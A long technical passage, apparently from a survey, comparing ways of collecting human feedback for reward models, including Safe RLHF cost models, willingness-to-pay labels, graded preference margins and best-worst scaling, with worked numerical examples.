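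Safe RLHF draws the line specifically for harm. Dai and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm, with higher costs for more harmful responses. Raters first labelled each response safe or unsafe. A response was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as self-harm or financial crime. Then they ranked responses to the same request twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For each pair, the loss of the cost model is

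loss = −log σ( cost(worse) − cost(better) ) − log σ( s₁ × cost(worse) ) − log σ( s₂ × cost(better) )

Here "worse" is the more harmful response, and s₁ and s₂ are the labels of the two responses, +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Dai and colleagues derive these two terms from the same formula by imagining a response with a cost of zero, on the boundary between safe and unsafe. An "unsafe" label then means that the response is judged more harmful than the imaginary one.

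Responses B and C are both unsafe. If the cost model gives B a cost of 1 and C a cost of 2, the three terms are 0.31, 0.13 and 0.31, and the loss is 0.75. Subtracting 3 from both costs doesn't change the first term but raises the loss to 3.75, so the safety labels fix the position of the line between safe and unsafe.

Labeling responses as safe or unsafe does not establish how severe the unsafe ones are. If two responses to different requests are both unsafe, they get the same label, and no comparison connects them. The label terms in the training loss also keep falling as the cost assigned to an unsafe response rises, so a response can get a high cost because it is obviously unsafe, even if the harm would be minor. A severity rating could separate how obvious the harm is from how serious it is.

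On test data from the first round of training, the cost model matched the raters' safety labels 95.6 percent of the time and their harmlessness rankings 74.5 percent. Its accuracy on the labels fell to about 85 percent in later rounds, when researchers added requests designed to provoke failures.

Dai and colleagues then trained a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit. The training procedure gave cost more weight when the average exceeded the limit and less when the average fell. This adjustment needs a meaningful zero, so a cost model trained only on comparisons could not support it. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two, which required the average response to be well inside the safe region. The share of responses that raters judged harmful fell from 53 percent to 2.5 percent over the three rounds. Harmlessness improved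 much less when they used an ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier as the cost model, which suggests that the comparisons provided information that the labels lacked.

### What followed Safe RLHF

Later researchers have kept separate models for helpfulness and harm but changed how training uses them. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) objects that a limit on average cost allows "safety compensation", in which very safe responses to some requests offset harmful responses to others. Averaging lets a cost of −3 on one request cancel a cost of 3 on another, although neither the labels nor the comparisons establish that the two are equal and opposite. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets the cost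 limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to models that handle images as well as text, and reports gains of about 34 percent in both safety and helpfulness.

Another criticism of the cost model comes from Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that comparisons can overwhelm the labels. In their example, two responses are safe, but raters consistently judge the second more harmful. The first has a fixed cost of −0.9. Five responses form ten possible pairs, so the paper weighs ten comparisons against five labels. The best-fitting cost for the second response is then about 0.1, which counts as unsafe.

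This calculation doesn't match the published loss, in which every comparison comes with a label term for each response. With one label term per comparison, the best cost for the second response is half that of the first, or −0.45, which is still safe. The problem could arise if a developer used fewer labels than comparisons, but combining the two doesn't inherently cause it.

The Safe RLHF cost model classified only 94 of 1,000 responses as safe. The classifier built by Pandit and colleagues accepted 786 of the same responses, and human experts agreed that 714 of those were safe. The older model had evidently rejected hundreds of harmless responses, possibly because it reacted to words such as "dangerous". In one case, a user wanted a realistic lock-picking scene for a book, and the model flagged a response that said to call a locksmith. Training a model with a loss that sets zero as the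 boundary between safe and unsafe responses doesn't guarantee that it will put new responses on the correct side.

Pandit and colleagues' replacement is a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, with no comparisons. When people judged harmlessness, the language model trained with this classifier won 59 percent of contests against Safe RLHF, counting each tie as half a win. Pandit and colleagues also changed the training method, so the classifier may account for only part of the improvement. They acknowledge that two labels can't express degrees of harm.

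Lian and colleagues found a drawback to combining the two kinds of training. When they added a classification loss to their version of the Bradley-Terry loss, the reward model's accuracy barely changed, but the average gap between passing and failing videos shrank from 3.72 to 2.97. The video generator they trained with this reward model also produced worse motion. But their pairs already came from pass and fail labels, so the extra loss added no new information. In Safe RLHF, by contrast, raters had also ranked responses that shared the same safety label.

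### Boundaries and unequal steps

Critics object that ratings are noisy near the boundaries between categories. Suppose a rater gives a 3 to anything that seems to fall between 2.5 and 3.5, and that the rater's impressions vary a little each time. A response that typically seems like a 3.0 will nearly always get a 3, but one at 3.5 will get a 3 half the time and a 4 the other half. Two almost identical responses can therefore end up a full point apart, while responses at 2.7 and 3.3 usually both get a 3. Lian and colleagues argue that scales create these artificial gaps and discard the rater's uncertainty. They cite an earlier set of video ratings in which Fleiss' kappa was below 0.1 in one trial, meaning agreement was barely better than chance.

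The steps between ratings may also be unequal. The lowest rating might cover everything from a dangerous dose to instructions for mass poisoning, while a 4 and a 5 differ only in tone. Squared error assumes equal steps, but ordinal regression avoids this assumption by learning the boundaries between ratings from the data. WildReward-8B, a public reward model that uses ordinal regression, selected responses with an average rating of 3.24 in the test by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, within the range of the other six models. Ordinal regression can't recover differences within a category, though, so the dangerous dose and the mass poisoning would still need separate labels.

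Defenders of ratings reply that clear categories and guidelines reduce the noise. For Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues wrote a guide with examples of the 14 types of harm, and hired 70 of about 200 candidates after a test that required 90 percent accuracy. They checked at least a tenth of every batch and required 90 percent agreement with their own answers. Separating harm from helpfulness also made the questions easier. Raters agreed with each other 66.5 percent of the time on safety and 69 percent on helpfulness, compared with 61.7 percent when a single preference covered both.

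A narrow question can even produce more agreement than a comparison. In a study by Lian and colleagues, five people judged the same kinds of videos both ways. They agreed on 77 percent of pass-or-fail judgments (Krippendorff's alpha 0.49) and 55 percent of comparisons (alpha 0.35). The result for Chinese paintings was the opposite, perhaps because a deformed hand is easier to define than artistic conception. A safety question such as "Does this response give a dose above the printed limit?" is more like asking whether a hand is deformed than judging artistic conception.

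Using several raters also helps. If half give a response a 3 and half give it a 4, the average of 3.5 recovers information lost when each person rounded. This works only if they put the boundary between 3 and 4 in roughly the same place, and the painting specialists used their scale very differently despite written definitions. A pass-or-fail question gives raters only one boundary to agree on, but it can't distinguish a dangerous dose from a mass poisoning. Each level added to record severity is another boundary they must agree on.

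## The case for recording how much better one response is

Suppose 95 percent of raters prefer a text without a typo to the same text with one, and 95 percent prefer correct medical advice to advice that could kill someone. The Bradley-Terry model gives both pairs the same best-fitting reward gap, ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, or about 2.94. The share of raters who prefer a response doesn't measure how much the difference matters, which is the case for asking them how much better the response is.

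Thurstone's full formula can represent the difference. When two texts differ by one typo, a rater's impressions of them rise and fall together, so their correlation r is close to 1. With both dispersions at 1, a 95 percent preference means the texts are 2.33 units apart if r is 0, but only 0.23 apart if r is 0.99. The Bradley-Terry model has no correlation term, and a developer couldn't work out r from the choices on a single pair anyway.

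Preference frequency can even put errors in the wrong order of importance. Spotting a dangerous dose takes more knowledge than spotting a typo. If only 60 percent of raters preferred the correct advice, the reward gap would be ln 1.5 = 0.41, about a seventh of the gap for the typo.

Clinicians have the knowledge to judge medical answers, but they often choose between them for reasons other than safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared clinicians' choices between medical answers with their ratings of the same answers. In 46 percent of 5,162 votes, the preferred answer scored no higher on harmlessness than the rejected one, and in 4 percent it scored lower. Many of these pairs were presumably two harmless answers, so the clinicians may have been right to choose on other grounds. But a developer who has only the choices can't tell which ones were about safety.

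### Trade-offs between requests

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) trace the problem to the data rather than to any particular formula. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, they prove that no training method using only ordinal comparisons can always pick the developer's preferred language model.

The proof needs only two requests, such as the earlier paracetamol and carpet questions, and two language models. One model answers with B and E, so it gives the milder dosing advice but sets the stain. The other answers with C and D, so it saves the carpet but endangers the user's liver. One developer cares more about preventing liver damage and prefers the first model. Another cares more about carpets and prefers the second. Both agree that B is better than C and D is better than E, so they give identical answers when they compare the responses to each request. A training method that receives only those answers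 must return the same model to both developers, so one gets the wrong model.

Recording how much better one response is matters only if training has to make answers to some requests worse in order to improve others. If a single model could give the best answer to every request, comparisons would be enough to find it. To test whether training makes such trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons while training a language model by direct preference optimisation. The average loss fell, but 27 percent of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of those may have had noisy labels, but it is hard to believe that all of them did.

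The theorem treats each comparison as a fixed fact about which response is better, so it doesn't cover what a developer might learn from people's inconsistency. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out that many repeated choices by one person would show how strong that person's preferences are, if the person chose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The typo example suggests that people don't choose that way. Preference datasets also tend to contain only one comparison of each pair, so the reward model has to estimate from similar pairs how often each response would be chosen.

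When users' preferences differ, comparisons do not always provide enough information to find the response with the highest average value, even if everyone follows the formula. Gölz and colleagues assign each response a value between 0 and 1 for each user. Suppose users pick a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99.3 percent of cases, and each user supplies one comparison. Then for any training method, there is some population in which the best response has about 2.5 times the average value of the response that the method produces. This happens because the sigmoid flattens out for strong preferences, so a user with a very strong preference adds little more to the count than one with a fairly strong preference.

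### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask raters for an amount of money. The rater ranks two responses and then enters the most they would pay to get the better one. At any higher price, they would rather keep the money and take the worse response. Economists call this amount willingness to pay. It suits the purpose because five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, whereas nobody can say that a rating of 5 is five times as good as a 1. The reward model then learns to match the payments:

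loss = ( r(x, better) − r(x, worse) − w )²

Here w is the payment. Suppose a rater would pay 5 dollars to get B instead of C and 20 cents to get D instead of E, and the reward model currently gives both pairs a reward gap of 1. The losses are (1 − 5)² = 16 and (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Training widens the first gap towards 5 and narrows the second towards 0.2. The Bradley-Terry loss would be 0.31 for each pair, and training would widen both gaps.

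Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough truthful payments, this procedure always selects the developer's preferred model. But it does not determine the constant for each request, so a developer could learn that fixing the paracetamol answer is worth 25 times as much as fixing the carpet answer and not know whether B is fit to send.

Five hired raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, priced more than 25,000 pairs for the dataset, drawn from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Arena. The raters reported that naming a price added 6 to 10 percent to the time for each pair. In one pair with a high payment, 6.34, the rejected answer to a question about data structures was only a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low payment, 0.13, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" adequately.

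Nobody had to pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum reply that economists often find stated and real payments to be fairly close, and a uniform exaggeration would do no harm because only the ratios matter. But Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, pooled earlier studies and found that people exaggerate more for products of higher value. If a rater overstated a 1-dollar improvement by a fifth and a 10-dollar improvement by double, a ratio of 10 to 1 would become nearly 17 to 1, and rescaling all of that rater's answers by the same factor would not correct it. A safety team might accept some extra weight on the worst failures, but it would be hard to know how much had been added.

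Harm to other people is a different problem, because a price measures what something is worth to the person paying. A user who wants help with a fraudulent email would pay for a more convincing one, and that price would leave out the harm to the victim. A rater could answer on the victim's behalf, but under the instructions that Whitfill and Slocum describe, raters are asked only what they would be happy to spend to get the preferred response.

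Raters also differ in how freely they spend imaginary money, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's payments by their standard deviation. This preserves the relative sizes of a rater's payments, but it assumes that all raters care equally in total. Someone who finds nearly all the differences between responses trivial ends up with the same spread of payments as someone who finds many of them alarming.

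Dividing by each rater's standard deviation can also erase real differences between pairs, because only one rater priced each pair in the training data. Suppose one rater receives two pairs that differ in style and would pay 1 and 3 dollars, while another receives two medical pairs and would pay 10 and 30. The standard deviations are 1 and 10, so both raters' payments become 1 and 3, and the tenfold difference in seriousness disappears. Randomly assigning thousands of pairs to each rater would mostly prevent this, but it wouldn't help with raters who simply care more. On a small separate set that several raters judged, their answers matched about 67 percent of the time.

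### What the payments added

Whitfill and Slocum's main evidence for the quality of these labels is that a model trained on payments predicted the payments on held-out pairs with 55.92 percent less error than a model trained on comparisons. This test favours the model trained on payments, but they argue that its advantage would have been small if the payments were only noise.

A lower error doesn't show that a model has learned from the sizes of the payments. If raters always chose the better response but then wrote down 1 or 3 at random, a model trained by squared error would learn to predict a gap of 2 for every pair, with an average squared error of 1. A Bradley-Terry model that predicted a gap of 4 would have an average squared error of (3² + 1²)/2 = 5. The first model's error would be 80 percent lower, even though it had learned nothing about which improvements matter. A fairer test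 would be to shuffle the sizes of the payments among the pairs, keep the direction of each choice, train again and measure how much of the advantage remained.

They also observe that the payments across the dataset bunch more tightly around the middle than they would under a logistic curve, and count this against the Bradley-Terry model. But the logistic curve in that model describes only how repeated judgments of one pair vary. How the gaps vary from pair to pair depends on which pairs the researchers happened to collect.

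The training experiments are better evidence. In the most direct one, raters judged two models that differed on only three requests. They compared and priced the responses to each request, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, and training on comparisons in 83 percent. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The published percentages imply that the rater sided with the payments in 32 of these, sided with the comparisons in 4 and had no overall preference in 12. However, the same people supplied the payments and the final verdicts, so a rater could have reached a verdict by adding up the three prices they had just written down. Whitfill and Slocum say they piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, which may also have inflated the effect.

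A simulation removed human error by having a reward model score pairs of responses. One language model learned from the exact differences in score, while another learned only which response scored higher. The first reached an average reward about 50 percent higher, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the second did after 14,000. One limitation is that the reward model had been tuned on the payment data, but a more important one is that it never misjudged a difference. The simulation shows how valuable accurate measures of preference strength would be, but not whether people can supply them.

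For the full test, Whitfill and Slocum trained language models on the real payments and on the same raters' choices. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs of responses that each model ordered the same way as the rater. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge how important the difference in each pair was and whether it was one of substance or style.

| Pairs | Trained on comparisons | Trained on payments |
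|---|---|---|
| All, counted equally | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Weighted by the rater's payment | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Differing mainly in substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Differing mainly in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |

The pattern fits the theory, since payments improved the results where more was at stake and worsened them on style. The results weighted by Claude are more convincing than those weighted by payments, because the payment weights again favour the model trained on payments. But guessing would score 50 percent, so neither model had learned much about the raters' preferences. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model, the payment-trained model reached 65 percent on all pairs and the other stayed at 50. With a stronger penalty, both fell to 34. The payment-trained model scored higher on the payment-weighted measure at all three penalty settings,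 but results that vary this much are poor evidence of the size of the benefit.

### Grades of preference and the losses that use them

Graded comparisons are a less demanding way to collect strength. For *Llama 2*, raters chose a response and then marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Meta turned these grades into a margin, m, and put it inside the sigmoid:

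margin loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m )

In one version, m was 3 for "significantly better", then 2, 1 and 0 for the weaker grades. In a gentler version, the values were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Wang and colleagues introduced an alternative for HelpSteer2-Preference that multiplies the ordinary loss by m:

scaled loss = −m × log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

They used 3 for "much better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". If the reward model scores B 1 point above C, the plain loss is 0.31. If a rater called B much better, the margin loss is −log σ(1 − 3) = 2.13 and the scaled loss is 3 × 0.31 = 0.94. The next table repeats the calculation for other gaps, which are negative when the reward model scores C above B.

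| Gap | Plain loss | Margin, "slightly better" | Margin, "much better" | Scaled, "slightly better" | Scaled, "much better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 2.13 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 4.02 | 1.31 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 4.02 | 6.00 | 3.05 | 9.15 |

Wang and colleagues object that the margin loss heavily penalizes a reward model that ranks two responses correctly but scores them too close together, as with the loss of 2.13 for a gap of 1. The scaled loss is largest for serious mistakes, such as the 9.15 in the bottom row. They also expect the scaled loss to work better with careless raters, who are more likely to pick the wrong response when the difference is slight.

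But the two losses train the reward model differently, as the typo example shows. Suppose all the raters, including the dissenting 5 percent, mark the typo pair "slightly better" and the medical pair "much better". Under the scaled loss, the best gap is still 2.94 for both pairs, because multiplying every term for the medical pair by 3 doesn't move the minimum. The larger weight gives the medical pair priority when the reward model can't fit everything, as if the pair appeared three times in the data. Under the margin loss, the best gaps are about 3.9 for the typo pair and 5.9 for the medical pair. The raters never estimated how much more the medical error mattered, so that difference of 2 comes almost entirely from the numbers Meta assigned to the grades.

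As with the plain loss, neither formula limits the gap when raters are unanimous, even if they all call the difference slight. Meta found that the margin pushed scores towards two extremes, which it calls a "binary split pattern", and that larger margins made the split sharper. This side effect is worrying for a safety model, because a mildly unsafe response such as B should score somewhere in the middle.

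The margin improved reward model accuracy for *Llama 2* by about half a percentage point, and Meta dropped the margin from its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cites "diminishing improvements after data scaling". If Meta was still measuring whether the reward model ranked responses correctly, as it had for *Llama 2*, that decision is weak evidence about whether margins improve the distances between scores.

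Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, criticise both losses as ad hoc, since neither comes from a model of how people assign grades and developers must set m by hand. Their alternative learns the boundaries between grades from the data, much as ordinal regression does for ratings:

chance of a grade = σ( upper boundary − gap ) − σ( lower boundary − gap )

Suppose training sets the boundary between "slightly better" and "better" at 1, and the boundary between "better" and "much better" at 2.5. For a gap of 2, the formula gives a 38 percent chance of "much better", a 35 percent chance of "better" and a 27 percent chance of anything weaker, including a preference for the other response. For a gap of 10, the chance of "slightly better" would be almost zero, so this loss, unlike the other two, penalises a gap that is too large for the grade.

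On 448 held-out pairs, the method predicted the exact grade 30 percent of the time and came within one grade 73 percent of the time. For a fair comparison, Afsharrad and colleagues took models trained with the older losses and fitted boundaries to their scores after training. The best of these models reached 16 and 49 percent. The method's reward model had evidently learned more about the strength of preference that raters report. The top grade still has no upper boundary, so every difference beyond 2.5 in the example counts as "much better".

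### One top grade for formatting and for danger

The instructions to raters largely determine whether "much better" means the same for style as for safety. Under Wang and colleagues' guidelines, raters choose "slightly better" only when the two answers don't differ in correctness and the gap is minor or a matter of taste. The typo fits that description, so graded comparisons do solve the example that plain comparisons can't. Raters choose "much better" when one answer is correct and the other isn't, but also when there are "major differences in readability and formatting". A rater who follows these guidelines would give the same grade when preferring a safe dose to a lethal one as when preferring a tidy table to a dense block of text. Both losses would then use the same m for the two pairs.

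Even for ordinary requests, raters at first agreed only moderately on which response was better and by how much. Their agreement on the raw answers was 0.489 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, where 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues filtered the data. The collection excluded unsafe content, so it provides no evidence on how raters would grade a dangerous response.

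Meta avoided some of the confusion by collecting safety comparisons separately, under their own guidelines, so that "significantly better" could refer to safety alone. But it tested the margin only on helpfulness. For safety, it tested an extra loss based on labels marking responses as safe or unsafe. With that loss, the share of unsafe responses scoring below a fixed threshold rose from 73 to 90 percent. A grade couldn't have replaced those labels, because it only compares two responses, and both were unsafe in 35 percent of Meta's safety pairs.

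Some researchers try to infer the strength of a preference without asking raters for it. *ResponseRank* uses signals such as how quickly a rater chose and how many raters agreed. It describes these signals as noisy and confounded, so it relies only on their relative order among similar comparisons. In safety comparisons, response time could make a strong preference look weak. A rater sees a typo at once but may need several minutes to look up a dose, and the method would treat the slow choice as a weak preference. Agreement among raters is another measure of choice frequency, so it has the problem described at the start of this section.

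*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) instead has raters say which of two preferences is stronger, and the two can concern different requests. A rater might judge that B's advantage over C matters more than D's advantage over E. If the reward model currently scores D 2 points above E, the margin for B over C becomes 2. If B scores only 1 point above C, the loss is −log σ(1 − 2) = 1.31, and training widens that gap while leaving D and E alone. The developer doesn't have to choose the margin m, and raters don't have to use vague labels such as "much better".

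This answer is ordinal, but it settles the choice between the two language models in Whitfill and Slocum's proof. Their theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only comparisons of responses to the same request. The answer doesn't show how many ruined carpets would outweigh one damaged liver. A developer whose model improves on a thousand household questions and gets worse on one medical question would still need to measure the size of those changes, or collect a great many comparisons of this kind.

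## The case for making raters spread their answers

A rating scale lets a rater give most responses the same number. On a five-point scale, for example, response C and the response that recommends taking the tablets with whisky both get a 1. Ties have the same effect in comparisons. When Zhao and colleagues had specialists judge Chinese paintings, those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the panel as a whole. Zhao and colleagues suggest that too many ties hide real differences in quality, though experts who are worse at seeing those differences would also declare more ties.

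Forced-spread designs limit how often a rater can give the same answer. Their supporters argue that people can usually rank two similar items if they have to. That ranking can be useful for safety. For example, a team that can read a hundred conversations a day needs to know which of a thousand "unacceptable" ones to read first.

### From banning ties to filling quotas

The mildest way to make raters spread their answers is to remove the tie option, as HelpSteer2-Preference did. Raters must then guess when two responses are equally good. If twenty raters judge the pair, their guesses split about evenly, which shows that the responses are close, but if only one does, the dataset records that rater's guess as a real preference.

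A full ranking makes raters give every response in a set a different rank. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), pairs of students ranked three responses to the same request from 1 to 3, with 3 for the most harmful. They gave any harmless response a 0, so they had to give different ranks only to the harmful ones.

Best-worst scaling, which market researchers also call MaxDiff, asks only for the two ends of the ranking. The rater sees a small set, usually of four items, and picks the highest and the lowest on some quality. For harmfulness, the usual score is

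score = (times picked as most harmful − times picked as least harmful) / times shown

Suppose a rater judges the paracetamol responses A, B and C, the carpet responses D and E, and the whisky response, F.

| Set | Most harmful | Least harmful |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | C | D |
| A, C, E, F | F | A |
| B, D, E, F | F | D |

Each response appears twice. The rater picked F as the most harmful both times, so it scores 1. C scores 0.5, A scores −0.5 and D scores −1. The rater never picked B or E, so the mild dosing error and the ruined carpet both score 0. More sets would separate them. For instance, the rater would pick B as the most harmful in a set of A, B, D and E. The method is efficient because two picks settle the order of five of the six pairs in a set. In the first set, only the order of A and B remains unknown.

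Quotas are the strictest design. Psychologists use them in Q-sorts, in which people sort statements by how much they agree with each one. In *Analysis of the Definition and Utility of Personal Health Records*, participants sorted 50 statements into nine categories that had to hold 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 statements. According to *How Sociotechnical Realignment and Sentiments Concerning Remote Work are Related*, the shape of the quota has little effect on the statistics, but using a quota encourages people to sort systematically.

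If a safety team gave raters 50 responses and the same quotas for harmfulness, the raters would have to put exactly two in the worst category, even if all 50 were harmless or ten were lethal. The best-known preference datasets, including Anthropic's and NVIDIA's, don't use quotas, and a reward model trained on quota-based labels would be unusual. Most of the evidence on forced spreading comes from best-worst scaling.

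### Consistency and cost

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had crowdworkers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. Workers rated each term from −4 to 4 in one task and picked the most positive and most negative of four terms in the other, a method called best-worst scaling. The researchers collected about 64,000 answers for each task, split them at random into two halves, ranked the terms from each half and correlated the two rankings. The average correlation, called split-half reliability, was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings.

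Best-worst scaling reached a reliability of 0.95 with three answers per term, while ratings needed ten. Its advantage was largest for positive phrases containing a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", where its reliability was 0.79 and that of ratings was 0.17. These phrases probably lie close together on the scale, so small inconsistencies in the ratings could easily change their order. When workers rated the same term twice, they changed their answer 37 percent of the time, by an average of 1.27 points.

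Kiritchenko and Mohammad matched the number of answers, but a best-worst answer takes more effort because the rater must read four items and make two choices. *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks* (Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) compared the times on sentences showing possible workplace bias, such as "You're a great engineer for a woman!" Labelling one sentence by category took 25 seconds, and a best-worst set took 60. At that ratio, three best-worst answers would take as long as about seven ratings. That is still less time than ten ratings would take, but more than half of the saving is gone. For all 107 sentences, best-worst scaling took about 3.5 hours per person, compared with 45 minutes for categories.

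Reliability also depends on the material. In *SemEval-2024 Task 1* (2024), speakers of African and Asian languages judged how closely pairs of sentences were related, and reliability ranged from 0.64 to 0.96 across the datasets.

A well-designed rating scale may do nearly as well. In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) ranked Amazon reviews using repeated best-worst choices, then looked for a cheaper method that would come close to that ranking. They recommend a simple slider. On 100 reviews, ratings from the slider and from a seven-point scale each had a correlation of 0.881 with the reviewers' star ratings. But product reviews range from very positive to very negative, so raters may find them easier to spread out than a batch of similar responses.

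### Offensive and hateful language

*Towards Ethics by Design in Online Abusive Content Detection* (2020) proposed using comparisons to measure the severity of abuse, because even people struggled with the boundaries between categories such as "hate speech" and "offensive". In *Ruddit* (2021), Hada, Sudhir and colleagues applied best-worst scaling to 6,000 Reddit comments. Each comment appeared in eight sets of four, and six people judged each set. Comparisons also helped with raters who had grown used to abuse, because they could still tell which of two comments was worse.

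The 725 crowdworkers earned $7.50 an hour and gave 95,255 answers. The split-half correlation of the scores was 0.88. If each answer took a minute, as it did for Glenn and colleagues, the labels cost about $12,000, or $2 a comment. Hada and colleagues did not collect ratings of the same comments, so their study doesn't show which format is more reliable for offensive language.

They also trained language models to predict the scores, using the squared-error loss of a regression reward model. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.886 with the scores. But zero has no fixed meaning on the scale it learned. Every set adds one "most offensive" and one "least offensive" pick, and every comment appears equally often, so the scores always average zero. In this sample, neutral comments dominated the middle of the scale. In a sample from a harsher forum, the same comments would have scored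 as less offensive.

Best-worst scores don't supply a cut-off for a filter either. In *Annotating Hate Speech*, Poletto, Basile and colleagues (2019) collected yes-or-no labels, ratings and best-worst choices for about 4,000 Italian tweets on immigrants, Muslims and Roma. Best-worst scaling took the most time and money. Raters answering the yes-or-no question called 635 tweets hateful. With best-worst scores, the number fell from 1,782 to 153 as the researchers raised the cut-off from 0 to 0.75.

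Poletto and colleagues conclude that best-worst scaling gives better training data for detecting hate speech. Their classifier's F1 score on hateful tweets, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.599 when trained on best-worst scores with a cut-off at 0, compared with 0.354 for yes-or-no labels. But nearly half the tweets counted as hateful at that cut-off, and F1 tends to be higher when the target is common. At the cut-off where 508 tweets counted as hateful, the closest to the yes-or-no count, F1 was only 0.281.

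### Reward models trained on the best and the worst

Researchers have begun to train reward models with these designs. *From Perception to Punchline* (2025) trained one on meme rankings derived from people's best-worst choices. A more common practice is to generate several responses to a request, have a judge pick the best and the worst, and train on that pair alone.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a Bradley-Terry model learns from such pairs. They assume that the judge never errs and, to get an exact formula, that the best and the worst come from two separate sets of N responses. When no single response is common, their result simplifies to

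score = (N − 1) × ln( F / (1 − F) ) + c(x)

Here F is the share of the language model's responses to the request that are worse than this one, and c(x) is a constant that depends on the request and can't be determined from the data. With sets of four, a response that beats 90 percent of the others scores 3 × ln 9 = 6.6 above one that beats half of them. The gap is the same whether the first response is slightly more polite or avoids a fatal overdose, because the formula depends only on rank.

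Larger sets can make each training pair more useful. Pukdee and colleagues used a public reward model as the judge and found that 2,048 pairs built from sets of 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 ordinary pairs. They suggest large sets when human labels are scarce. But finding the best of 16 items takes 15 pairwise comparisons, whereas they say it takes at most log₂ N, or four, which is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. The 2,048 sets would need 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the ordinary pairs. Large sets save human effort only if people can pick out the best item at a glance, as they might with images.

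### The same ranks for harmless and dangerous batches

Suppose four responses have true severities of 0, 2, 4 and 6 out of 100, and another four have severities of 60, 70, 80 and 90. A perfectly accurate rater ranks each batch 1, 2, 3, 4. If the developer spreads these ranks evenly over the full scale, both batches get scores of 0, 33, 67 and 100. The nearly harmless response with a severity of 6 scores 100, while the serious one with a severity of 60 scores 0.

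Ordinary comparisons lack information about each batch's overall level, so they leave open which batch is more severe. Spread-out ranks create a worse error, because a regression reward model trained on them wrongly learns that the batches are equally severe.

*Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a study of excessive praise by language models, turned relative scores into ratings. People made 718 best-worst choices about how intense different examples of praise were, and the researchers stretched the resulting scores onto a scale from 1 to 7. They used these ratings to check language-model raters that had scored each example directly on that scale. The conversion keeps the examples in order, but the numbers still depend on which examples the researchers collected. If they had collected only lavish praise, some of it would have ended up near the bottom of the scale.

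Atil and colleagues noticed a similar problem in their own data. A response labelled 1 is the least harmful in a set labelled 1, 2, 3 but the most harmful in a set labelled 0, 0, 1. They therefore rejected the usual measures of agreement. Yet they averaged the labels to compare language models, which treats a 1 as the same amount of harm in both sets.

A forced-choice personality test might make people choose between "I work hard" and "I am kind", so that they can't claim every virtue. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020), in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, cite a meta-analysis showing that such tests greatly reduce faking. But under traditional scoring, everyone's scores add up to the same total, so someone who is very hardworking and very kind can get the same result as someone who is barely either. Psychologists call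 such scores ipsative, meaning that they show how a person's traits compare with each other but not how that person compares with anyone else. Similarly, ranking a batch of responses shows how they compare with each other but not how they compare with responses in other batches.

Ipsative scores also distort the relations between traits. According to *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)*, the average correlation among k traits has to be −1/(k − 1). With four traits that is −0.33, even if people who have one of them usually have the other three. In simulations by Schulte and colleagues, measuring more traits did not fully solve the problem when all the statements pointed in the same direction. The scores stayed partly ipsative even with 30 traits and a modern scoring method based on Thurstone's law.

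### Mixed sets and shared reference items

Designers can avoid the worst of these errors by mixing severe and harmless items and showing each item in several sets. The table gives the best-worst scores of the eight responses when an accurate rater sees each batch only by itself, and when the same rater sees all 70 possible sets of four.

| True severity | Score, batches kept apart | Score, all mixed sets |
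|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.57 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.29 |
| 6 | 1 | −0.09 |
| 60 | −1 | 0.09 |
| 70 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 80 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 90 | 1 | 1.00 |

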